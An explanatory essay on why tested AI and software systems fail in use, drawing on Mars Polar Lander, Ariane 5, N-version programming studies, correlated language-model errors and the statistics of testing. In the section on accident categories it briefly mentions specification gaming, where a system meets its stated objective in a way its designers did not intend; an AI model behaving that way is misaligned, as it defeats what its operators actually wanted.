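# Why tested AI systems fail in use, and how their failures differ from those of mechanical parts

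## What does it mean for a system to fail when no part of it is broken?

People usually say a machine has failed when one of its parts wears out, cracks or burns through, but software can do harm when nothing is broken. A program can run exactly as written, on a working computer, and still wreck a vehicle or mislead a doctor because its builders left something out or assumed something untrue. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems built by machine learning, in which a computer derives its rules from examples, can fail in the same way. They are also harder to check, because nobody writes their rules down and the main evidence that they work is often a score on a sample of cases. Reliability engineering, the discipline that predicts and prevents breakdowns, was developed for physical parts, and its methods apply only partly to such systems.

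A spacecraft that carried no machine learning at all shows the basic problem most plainly.

### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

On 3 December 1999, NASA's Mars Polar Lander turned to enter the Martian atmosphere. This pointed its antenna away from Earth, as planned, and NASA never heard from it again. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson reconstructed what most likely happened. Each of the three landing legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled when the foot touched the ground. The flight software then had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds, or their thrust might tip the lander over. But the sensors also gave a brief false signal much earlier, when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the programmers did not account for it. The software stored the false signal as a touchdown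 and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface, when it began to act on touchdown data.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, appointed a review board, whose *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) describes the mechanism in detail. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and took two positive readings in a row to mean touchdown. In trials, the jolt of the opening legs produced false pulses whose average length ranged from 5 to 33 milliseconds. A pulse of 20 milliseconds or more always covered two readings, and a pulse under 10 never did. Whether a pulse between those lengths covered two depended on the timing of the readings.

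The legs opened about 1,500 metres up, with the lander still on its parachute. The sensors soon went back to normal, but the stored value stayed at "true" because no line of code reset it. At 40 metres the software checked for sensors that were stuck on. All of them passed, because they were reading correctly by then. With a touchdown already recorded and a sensor marked healthy, the software could now shut off the engines. The mission's published plan, *Entry, Descent And Landing*, was for the lander to descend the last stretch at a constant speed, with its engines running until the footpads touched the ground. Instead it would have fallen from 40 metres and hit at about 22 metres per second, roughly nine times the intended landing speed. Engineers on the next lander, planned for 2001, fixed the problem by adding one line of code.

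The project's system-level requirements included a sentence that should have prevented all this. It barred any use of the sensor data until the lander had descended to 12 metres above the surface, a figure later changed to 40. The people who wrote it meant it to protect against failed sensors and stray signals, but they did not state that purpose in the text. JPL's board found that when engineers carried the requirements over into the software specification, they copied everything relevant except that sentence. Testers checked the code against the software specification, so no test covered the omitted requirement.

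The team had other chances to catch the mistake. A leg test in June 1997 showed the false signal two weeks before the review of the touchdown code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the review. A year later the team opened the legs with the flight software running. That test might have exposed the problem, but the sensors were wired wrongly because of an error in a drawing. Technicians fixed the wiring and did not repeat the test. The software did pass a trial with a sensor stuck on, which gave the engineers some confidence in it. A test engineer on the 2001 lander eventually found the flaw by accident. He pressed a touchdown button too early, let go when he noticed, and was surprised to see the engines cut out before the landing.

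This evidence doesn't prove that the engines shut down early on Mars, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The board saw "little doubt" that early shutdown was the probable cause, but it could not rule out six other plausible causes, including a landing site too rough to survive and a heat shield pierced by a micrometeoroid. Its reasons were good. Engineers twice opened the 2001 lander's legs at Martian temperatures, and both trials produced pulses that would have cut the engines. So the flaw was there. It would very probably have destroyed the lost lander if the lander got that far in working order, but nobody can check whether it did.

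### Fault, failure, specification and intent

The Polar Lander case shows the differences between four things that people confuse in everyday speech. A *fault* is a condition inside a system that can lead to harm, such as a cracked seal or, here, the line of code that should have reset the stored value. A *failure* is an event in which a system does not do what its users need. A fault can exist for a long time without causing a failure, as this one did through the tests and an eleven-month flight. The *specification* is the written requirement, score or objective that engineers build a system to meet. The *intent* is what people want of the system, much of which nobody writes down.

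The goal was a soft landing. The software specification had four lines on touchdown sensing, and the code satisfied all of them when read literally. It checked the sensors at the required rate, looked for stuck sensors when required, and declared a landing after two consecutive positive readings from a sensor it had not marked as bad.

The two main accounts differ on whether any part of the lander failed. Leveson writes of her five spacecraft accidents that in most cases the components did what their specifications required and therefore "did not fail". JPL's board wrote that the software, which engineers had meant to ignore early signals, "was not properly implemented". Both descriptions can be right, because the code met the software specification but not the system requirement one level up. The landing failed by either standard, but whether a part counts as broken depends on which document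 it is judged against.

Engineers use the word "failure" in different ways. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) follows a broad convention and counts any deviation from expected performance as a failure. That covers the lander, but it leaves open whose expectations matter. Leveson uses the word only for parts that depart from their specifications, and she doubts that it makes sense for software at all, since software is pure design and has nothing to wear out. A definition based on what users need has a large advantage for AI because it still applies when the specification itself is wrong.

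### Random failures and design faults

A *random failure* is the breakdown of a physical part through wear, stress or chance. Nobody can predict when a particular pump will seize, but a manufacturer with records of ten thousand pumps can often predict quite accurately how many will seize in a year. A *design fault* is a mistake or missing assumption that is present in every copy from the start and causes harm when certain conditions occur. IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems, makes the same distinction and uses the term "systematic" for failures caused by design faults.

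If NASA had sent ten identical Polar Landers, all ten would have had the same flaw at launch, and new hardware would not have removed it. The outcome would still have depended partly on chance. A false pulse of 15 milliseconds covers two readings about half the time, so a lander whose legs gave only short pulses might have landed safely. A design fault can therefore look random from outside, because the triggering condition varies from one landing to the next even though the fault does not.

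The lander's designers had planned for random failure. If the sensor in one leg was dead, the next leg to touch the ground would trigger the engine shutdown. This was a sensible precaution, but it also meant that a false signal from any one of the three legs was enough to shut the engines down. In one of the two trials with the 2001 legs, the signal from a single leg would have done this. A backup doesn't protect against a flaw it shares with the main system. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, Leveson recounts, the main and backup guidance computers both shut down over the same unexpected input.

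### When the parts work and the combination does not

Leveson also distinguishes two kinds of accident. A *component failure accident* begins when a part stops doing its job, as when a valve sticks or a tank leaks. In a *component interaction accident*, which she calls a system accident in her spacecraft study, the parts do what their designers specified and the harm comes from the way they combine. On Polar Lander, the legs opened properly. The sensors responded to the jolt as sensors of that type always did, the software counted two readings, and the engines shut down on command. Replacing every part with a more durable version would not have prevented the loss.

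She attributes such accidents to complexity and to tight coupling, where parts act on one another so directly that a disturbance in one spreads before anyone can intervene. In her view, software makes both worse because it lets engineers build systems with more interactions than they can plan for or understand. The trade magazine Control quotes her as saying that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed".

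That claim is a little too strong, even for her own cases. Mars Climate Orbiter, the lander's sister craft, was lost ten weeks earlier. It came in too low over the planet because a file of thruster data was in English units and the navigators took it to be metric. Thomas Young, who chaired an independent review of NASA's Mars programme, told Congress that the specification had called for metric units (Young, in *Testimony of Thomas Young*). So one component did depart from its specification, although nothing had worn out or snapped. Design faults and interaction accidents overlap a good deal, but a design fault can also lie within a single component, where an inspector with the right document could find it. The Polar Lander flaw was harder to find because the software document omitted the sentence that the code violated.

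### What a test score measures

After the accident, an engineer could at least point to the place where a line was missing, but a machine-learning system has no such place. To build a program that tells from a photograph whether a mark on the skin is cancerous, its makers collect many thousands of photographs of marks that doctors have already diagnosed. They start with a *model*, a long formula containing perhaps millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose starting values are more or less arbitrary. The formula turns a photograph into a guess. A scoring rule measures how far the guess is from the right answer, and a standard procedure then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. *Training* means repeating these steps over the whole collection, often many times.

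Training produces a set of numbers that gives good answers on those photographs. Nobody has written down what a cancer looks like, and it is hard to work that out from the numbers afterwards. The scoring rule and the examples are, in effect, the specification. If the examples leave something out, there is no written description in which a reviewer could notice the gap.

Good answers on the training photographs prove little, because a large model can memorise those photographs. The makers therefore set some photographs aside before training and use them only at the end. These are the *held-out test set*, and the share the model gets right is the test score.

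Suppose the model is right with probability p on a case drawn at random from some population, and the makers test it on n cases drawn independently from that same population. The score will then be close to p, with a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 95% on 10,000 photographs, that is about 0.2 percentage points, so the makers can trust the score for that population. The formula doesn't apply to photographs from anywhere else. Testing ten times as many photographs from the same clinics would shrink the typical error by about two thirds, but the makers would learn nothing more about how the model performs on people who never visit those clinics.

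Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the model is right on 96% of photographs of light skin and 70% of photographs of dark skin, and dark skin makes up 2% of the test set. The model's score is 0.98 × 96 + 0.02 × 70, or about 95.5%. If the program is then released to a public in which 30% of users have dark skin, the share of correct answers drops to 0.70 × 96 + 0.30 × 70, or 88.2%, and the rate of mistakes more than doubles. The model's parameters have not changed. It was always this inaccurate on dark skin, but the test set had too few photographs of dark skin for those mistakes to lower the score much.

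*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. The usual kind of test set doesn't reveal this difference, because developers commonly shuffle one collection of data and split it into training and test sets. The test photographs therefore come from the same clinics, cameras and kinds of patient as the training photographs. Testing on them shows whether the model has learned more than the individual training pictures. Using the score to predict performance after release also requires assuming that future cases will resemble the test cases, and that assumption needs evidence other than the score.

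### Robustness, specification and assurance

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts unexpected AI failures into three categories. It illustrates them with short scenarios, described as fictional but plausible and, in most cases, based on real incidents. These scenarios can show how an accident might unfold, but they aren't evidence of how often accidents happen.

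A failure of *robustness* occurs when abnormal or unexpected inputs cause a system to malfunction. In one fictional scenario, a company releases a skin-cancer app that did very well in field tests, and millions of people use it to decide whether to see a doctor. A few years later, health researchers notice a sharp rise in late-stage skin cancer among Black patients. An inquiry finds that the company had trained and tested the app mainly on data from northern Europe. An "unexpected input" can be an ordinary photograph taken by an ordinary customer.

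In a failure of *specification*, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In another invented story, wildfires burn near Los Angeles and an overturned truck blocks the freeway. Navigation apps direct drivers onto nearby side roads, where traffic is light because the residents have evacuated, and the fire traps the cars. The routing rule worked as written, but it did not account for fire. Arnold and Toner also include specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

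A failure of *assurance* means that people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it operates. Mars Polar Lander is a real example, if the category can be stretched to include a machine without AI. To save money, the project chose to send no data during the descent. JPL's board thought this choice defensible for the project alone but not for the wider Mars programme, because the loss left no clue for the builders of the next lander. Live data would not have saved this lander, since radio signals take minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, but it would have told engineers what went wrong.

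The categories overlap. In another fictional scenario, a windstorm disrupts the sensors at a chemical plant, the control system keeps showing "safe", and operators leave the exhaust vents open while the plant produces a cloud of chlorine. Arnold and Toner place this under robustness because bad input triggered the failure. It could also go under assurance, since the operators relied on a display that didn't warn them its data was bad. Arnold and Toner claim only that a failure "often fits" one of their categories, and the Polar Lander case fits all three, because the software could not handle a false pulse, a requirement never reached the programmers, and nobody could watch the descent.

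## How do failures of AI differ from failures of mechanical parts?

Pumps seize for physical reasons, at different times, and usually independently of one another. Reliability engineers built their formulas on those facts, and the formulas work well enough that airlines fly twin-engined jets across oceans. Copies of a program or a trained model don't fail this way, so an engineer who applies the same formulas to them can be off by a factor of a thousand when estimating how often the whole system will fail.

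### How a part's failure rate changes with age

A part's *hazard rate* is the chance per hour that it will break, given that it still works. For many kinds of part, this rate starts high because badly made copies break early, stays low and level for a long time, then climbs as the remaining parts wear out. A graph of the rate against age looks like the cross-section of a bathtub. The textbook chapter *Systematic Failures, Especially Software* uses the term "random hardware failures" only for failures in the level stretch.

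If the hazard rate there is λ, the probability that a part still works at age t is

R(t) = exp(−λt).

A hypothetical pump with a constant failure rate λ of one failure per 10,000 hours has a probability of exp(−0.1), or about 90%, of running for 1,000 hours without failing, and about 37% of reaching 10,000 hours. A pump that has already run for 10,000 hours is as likely as a new one to last another 1,000, so replacing it early does not make a failure less likely.

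Wear needs a different formula. Engineers often use the Weibull distribution, in which

h(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1) and R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β).

Here h(t) is the hazard rate at age t, and η, the time scale, is the age by which about 63% of parts have broken. The shape number β determines which part of the bathtub curve the formula describes. The hazard rate falls with age when β is below 1, stays constant when β is 1, and rises when β is above 1. A pump with β = 3 and η = 10,000 hours has a 99.9% chance of lasting its first 1,000 hours. If it reaches 10,000 hours, it has only a 72% chance of lasting 1,000 more, so replacing it on a schedule makes sense.

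A trained model has no curve of this kind. Its parameters are numbers in a file, and an intact copy of the file works the same after ten years as on the first day. If the model's performance gets worse, either someone has changed the file or the cases it is used on have changed.

The level stretch of the bathtub, where the chance of failure is small and the same at every use, often does not fit software either. The inputs that trigger a fault can lie close together, forming what Peter Bishop calls a "blob" defect, and in a control system each input tends to resemble the one before. Bishop's *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* finds that if the inputs drift at random, the probability of failure falls as the time since the last failure grows. This is because the inputs have probably drifted far from those that trigger the fault. The fault is still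 there, and the program will fail again if the inputs drift back to it.

### The arithmetic of backups

When one part isn't reliable enough, engineers install two. Suppose a safety system has two channels, each able to do the whole job, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

But a flood can drown both channels, and a mechanic can make the same slip on each. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. Suppose a share c of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable every channel at once. With p for the probability that one channel fails, the probability that two fail together is about

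cp + ((1 − c)p)².

When p is 1/1,000 and a tenth of failures are shared, the first term is 1/10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. Shared causes therefore account for nearly all of the result, and they still do when c is much smaller. The table also shows the effect of adding a third channel to a system that fails only when all its channels fail.

| Share of failures in common | Two channels fail together | Three channels fail together |
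|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If only one failure in a hundred is shared, two channels are about eleven times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent. If one in ten is shared, adding a third channel provides almost no extra protection.

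For many machines, it is fair to assume that parts fail independently, because physical wear affects each part separately. Two bearings wear out separately even when they come from the same factory. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that independence can't automatically be assumed for software. Two computers that run identical software on identical inputs share every design fault, so for those faults c is 1 and the backup adds nothing, though it still protects against a burnt-out power supply.

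A backup can even do harm, because the system that compares the channels and decides which to trust can itself fail. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software. All the software problems found in flight testing came from the system that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

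### Two computers, one number

The Ariane 5 rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measured its attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. One supplied data to the main computer while the other ran alongside as a backup. On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds into the rocket's first flight, both shut down, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to one conversion between number formats. The software tried to convert a 64-bit value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't go above 32,767. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4, where the value stayed small enough to fit. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, so the value exceeded the limit and the software raised an error. The specification required the unit running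 the software to record the details of any such error and stop its processor.

The backup stopped first. The active unit stopped at the same calculation one 72-millisecond data cycle later. It then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the airflow tore the rocket apart.

The calculation had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it had allowed a quick restart if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, and launch crews had used that feature once, in 1989. The engineers had found seven variables whose conversion might overflow, but they protected only four, to limit the load on the processor. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody checked that belief against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out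 of the unit's requirements.

The board criticized the shutdown rule more than the overflow, attributing it to a culture of planning only for random hardware failures. If a chip burns out, it is right to switch off its unit and use the backup, but here the rule switched off two units that the board described as "still healthy". One remedy in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* was that no sensor should ever stop sending its best estimate.

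### Programs that different people wrote

An obvious response to the Ariane 5 failure is to give the backup different software. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write the same program from one set of requirements. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method assumes that teams working separately make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs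 on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, when their individual failure rates would lead us to expect about 126 such tests if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The students' training doesn't explain these shared failures, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all appeared in programs from both universities.

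Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary geometry errors. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of those cases. This omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

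The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done. They had claimed only that the method may deliver less than a calculation that assumes independent failures predicts, not that several versions are useless. According to Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Hatton reanalysed Knight and Leveson's data in 1997 and found that a majority vote among three versions cut failures by a factor of five to nine. If the same programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been several hundredfold.

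In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. They also argue that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to AI agents that write software, instead of to students. They had 23 models each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200-test screen. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

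Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a majority vote of three failed 131 times, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. That is a threefold improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, trios would have averaged less than one failure each over the million tests.

Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults reflected a flaw in the specification, but Ron and colleagues, who used the same document, blame most of the errors on its hard or ambiguous passages. One possible reason for the difference is that Knight and Leveson's students could email questions, and everyone received the answer when a question exposed a general flaw. Ron and colleagues' agents had only the written material. If this guess is right, the agents all lacked information that the students had been able to get.

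*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of errors among language models that answer questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. If each had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random picks. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which is a problem for using better models to check one another.

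The random baseline underestimates how often independent models would give the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are attractive to everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes this point and corrects for how attractive each wrong option is. On a set of difficult science questions, its measure of shared wrong answers ranged from 0.465 for one pair of models to 0.021 for another. A buyer who wants a second opinion can therefore do much better than picking two well-known models, but needs to measure the overlap between candidates first.

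An error that models share harms a majority vote about as much whether it comes from their training or from a misleading question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%, but a vote can't pick out the right answer when more models choose the same wrong one. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right on more than 99% of questions.

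Shared judgement also matters when models are used separately rather than to vote. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been weak, so the models' agreement may not all be error. But if one model misjudges an applicant, the others are more likely to misjudge them too.

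### A fleet that stopped together

When a company runs thousands of copies of one model, there is no diversity among them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service in the city.

The company says its cars were designed to treat a junction with a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the software sometimes sent requests to remote workers to confirm that it was safe to go. So many lights had failed at once that these requests piled up, and some cars stood waiting for an answer.

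The remote workers were the backup, and a small team is enough if cars run into problems separately. Waymo had adopted the confirmation step out of caution when it had fewer cars on the road. The power cut caused the same problem for the whole fleet on the same afternoon. Many human drivers also handled the dark traffic lights badly, but they did not all have to wait for the same small group of people before moving.

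### Warning signs and finding the fault

Wear often produces detectable signs before a mechanical part fails, though not every part shows them. A worn bearing runs hot and starts to vibrate, and a fatigue crack grows slowly enough for an inspector to measure it on successive visits. Whole maintenance programmes depend on such signs.

Design faults seldom cause measurable deterioration before a failure. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that counts its own runs in a 16-bit counter. On the run after the counter reaches its limit of 65,535, it wraps round to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. Until then, every answer is right and nothing an engineer could measure gets worse. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) points out that good behaviour in one context is usually little evidence of good behaviour in a similar one, because digital systems can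 change abruptly from one input to the next. A program that handles the number ten can still go wrong on nine, whereas a bridge that has carried a ten-tonne lorry will carry a nine-tonne one.

Trained models seem to offer their own warning sign, because a user can ask the same question several times and see whether the answer changes, but consistent answers can still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined science questions that both OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models got wrong. When they gave the same wrong answer, their consistency was high, at about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude on a scale from 0 to 1. The two companies' models had only 46 questions in common, and some of the results could be due to chance, so the study shows that such errors exist but not how common they are.

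Investigators can reproduce a failure caused by a design fault, which a mechanic cannot do with the original failure of a seized pump. The Ariane investigators recovered both reference units, read their memories and reproduced the failure in simulation, and could then identify the instruction that caused it.

People who investigate a trained model can often reproduce a mistake if they have the original input and the exact version of the model, and if they control for the randomness many systems use in choosing words. They usually can't trace the mistake to a single instruction, because it comes from a great many parameters acting together. A mechanic can replace a faulty pump without changing the rest of the plant, but developers who retrain a model to remove one mistake may also change its answers to other questions.

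### Does software have a failure rate?

Leveson, who views software as pure design, complains in her spacecraft study that accident boards keep recommending failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list each way a part can break and trace the results. She argues that such methods were developed for random wear and are not very effective against design errors. A blog post, Entropic Thoughts' *Software Never Fails*, extends the argument to language models. Its author asked one for ten famous software accidents and got the same accident twice. The author does not consider this a random failure, because the unreliability was part of the design from the start.

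In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood and Strigini also call software "pure design", but they reach the opposite conclusion, that the same measures of reliability suit systematic and random faults, even if the detailed models differ. They accept that a program which fails on a certain input, in a certain internal state, will fail whenever the two recur until someone fixes the fault. In their account, "systematic" describes only how a fault turns into a failure, not when. Nobody knows which inputs cause failures, since engineers who knew would have fixed the program already, and nobody knows when such an input will next arrive. The user therefore sees failures at unpredictable times, which can only be described with probability.

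This reply seems right but incomplete. The Mars Polar Lander's fault was already present before launch, but whether it did harm depended on the length and timing of a pulse, which nobody could predict. A language model also picks its words partly at random. The share of wrong answers in a test is an estimate of a failure probability, even if it isn't called one.

Daniels and Tudor reject the use of statistics to estimate software reliability. They note that the usual models assume the same probability of success at every run, and they give cases where this is false. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run without error for 35,040 hours, and then fail on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each also gives little evidence of whether one copy will survive its second hour. The industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts statistical evidence about software,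 but the aviation guidance DO-178C does not treat software like hardware with a known failure rate.

The leap-year program is a reason to use failure rates carefully, but only a weak reason to reject them. Four years without a 29 February are a biased sample of dates, so the failure rate they give holds only for similar dates. Daniels and Tudor say that an estimate needs identical operating conditions, and Littlewood and Strigini are unlikely to disagree. A pump's failure rate depends on its conditions too. But a slightly heavier load usually makes a pump only slightly less reliable, whereas a slightly different trajectory made Ariane's guidance software, which had a good flight record, certain to fail.

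An AI system does have a failure rate under stated conditions, but an engineer can't assume that the rate holds under new conditions, or multiply it by itself to get the chance that two copies fail together. Leveson's advice also still applies. A company that knows its model fails once in 1,000 cases shouldn't accept that rate as it would accept chance failures in pumps, because the model's failures have causes that someone may be able to find.

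### Where the contrast breaks down

Mechanical engineers have learned about design faults from accidents. The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner in regular service. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, one after about 1,300 flights and the other after about 900. Investigators submerged another Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights, until the metal tore at the corner of a window.

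The cracks came from fatigue, which is a form of wear. But every Comet of that type had the same high stresses around its openings, and the makers had assumed a much longer life, partly because of a misleading test. They had first loaded a section of cabin far beyond normal pressure to prove its strength, then put it through more than 15,000 pressure cycles before it failed. The overload had stretched the metal at the weak points, which made the section more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft that carried passengers.

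The space shuttle Challenger was lost on 28 January 1986 when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, and all seven people on board died. Two rubber rings sealed the joint, the second as a backup for the first. Unusual cold at launch stiffened both rings. Pressure at ignition also bent the joint, which could lift the backup ring off its seat. NASA had recognised this danger and in 1982 stopped classing the joint as having a reliable backup, but it kept flying the shuttle. Rings had come back damaged from earlier flights, so there had been warnings of this fault. Leveson lists poor reporting of problems and a lack of trend analysis among the reasons for the accident.

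Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triple-redundant system. They add that hardware designers search for such common causes and change the design to remove them, rather than simply assuming that separate parts will fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini see the difference between hardware and software as one of degree, since design faults cause all software failures, while random breakdowns caused most hardware failures until recently. In their view, engineers know enough, at least in principle, to prevent machines from failing through bad design, though some still do. Nobody has comparable knowledge of trained models.

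AI can also fail the way mechanical parts do, because it runs on chips, and chips break. A dead chip is easy to notice, but some faulty ones keep working and occasionally make a calculation error. Engineers at Google reported in 2021 that they found a few such processor cores in every several thousand machines. At Meta, one core calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as zero, when the answer is about 156, without causing a crash or setting off an alarm. Cosmic rays can also flip single digits in a computer's memory.

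These hardware faults are random failures, like those of mechanical parts, and the established remedies work on them. A second chip that repeats the calculation will rarely make the same mistake, and error-correcting memory can repair a flipped bit. But large models train on thousands of chips for weeks, and if a faulty chip corrupts the parameters without anyone noticing, the developers will copy the damage into every version they release, turning a random failure into a design fault that all of them share.

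## Why can a system pass its tests and still be unsafe?

Testers usually estimate how often a system fails by running it many times and counting the failures. People tend to conclude too much from a count of zero. A widely used product can fail thousands of times a day even after passing a thousand properly run tests. In practice, many tests also leave out conditions that matter or mark wrong answers as right.

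### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails on each use with probability p, and the result of one test has no effect on the next. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. Statisticians commonly ask how large p could be before a record this clean had less than a 5% chance of happening. To find out, they solve

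(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 0.3%. If people then use the system a million times a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show whether it is. Reducing the bound to one failure a day at that level of use would take about three million tests without a failure.

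A single failure among the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Developers usually fix the cause of a failure and continue testing, but the earlier tests were run on a different program from the fixed one. A cautious tester would restart the count after each fix, particularly if it involved retraining a model.

The tests also have to differ in substance. Suppose testers write 100 questions and word each one ten different ways. A model that can answer one wording can probably answer the other nine, so the 1,000 results may provide little more evidence than 100 would, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be nearer 3% than 0.3%.

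### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems have to be far more reliable than this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a typical aviation requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once, and one failure would be a very poor basis for an estimate. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate throughout the flight. If the rate varies, testers need even more time because they must measure it separately for each stage.

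Engineers have tried to solve this problem by extrapolating from the faults they find. A program fails less often as programmers remove bugs, and a curve fitted to the improvement might predict when it will be good enough. Butler and Finelli try this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they removed six. To meet the aviation requirement while handling ten inputs a second, it could fail on no more than about three inputs in a million billion. The fitted curve reaches that level after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Both figures assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the range where anyone has data.

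Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives only one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough. A company can also test a language model quickly, by running millions of questions through many copies overnight, but someone must still decide whether each answer is correct. Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than running the program. For example, if a doctor has to read every answer, the doctor's time limits the number of tests.

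Few specialists dispute this limit. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest". Daniels and Tudor point out that even IEC 61508 acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They used 2013 figures, which put American road deaths at about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

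That is the easiest version of the question, because it assumes the cars never kill anyone during the test. The table shows the miles needed for harder versions, and for injuries and crashes as well as deaths. All figures are for 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
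|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

For deaths, the last row would take the same hundred cars about 500 years.

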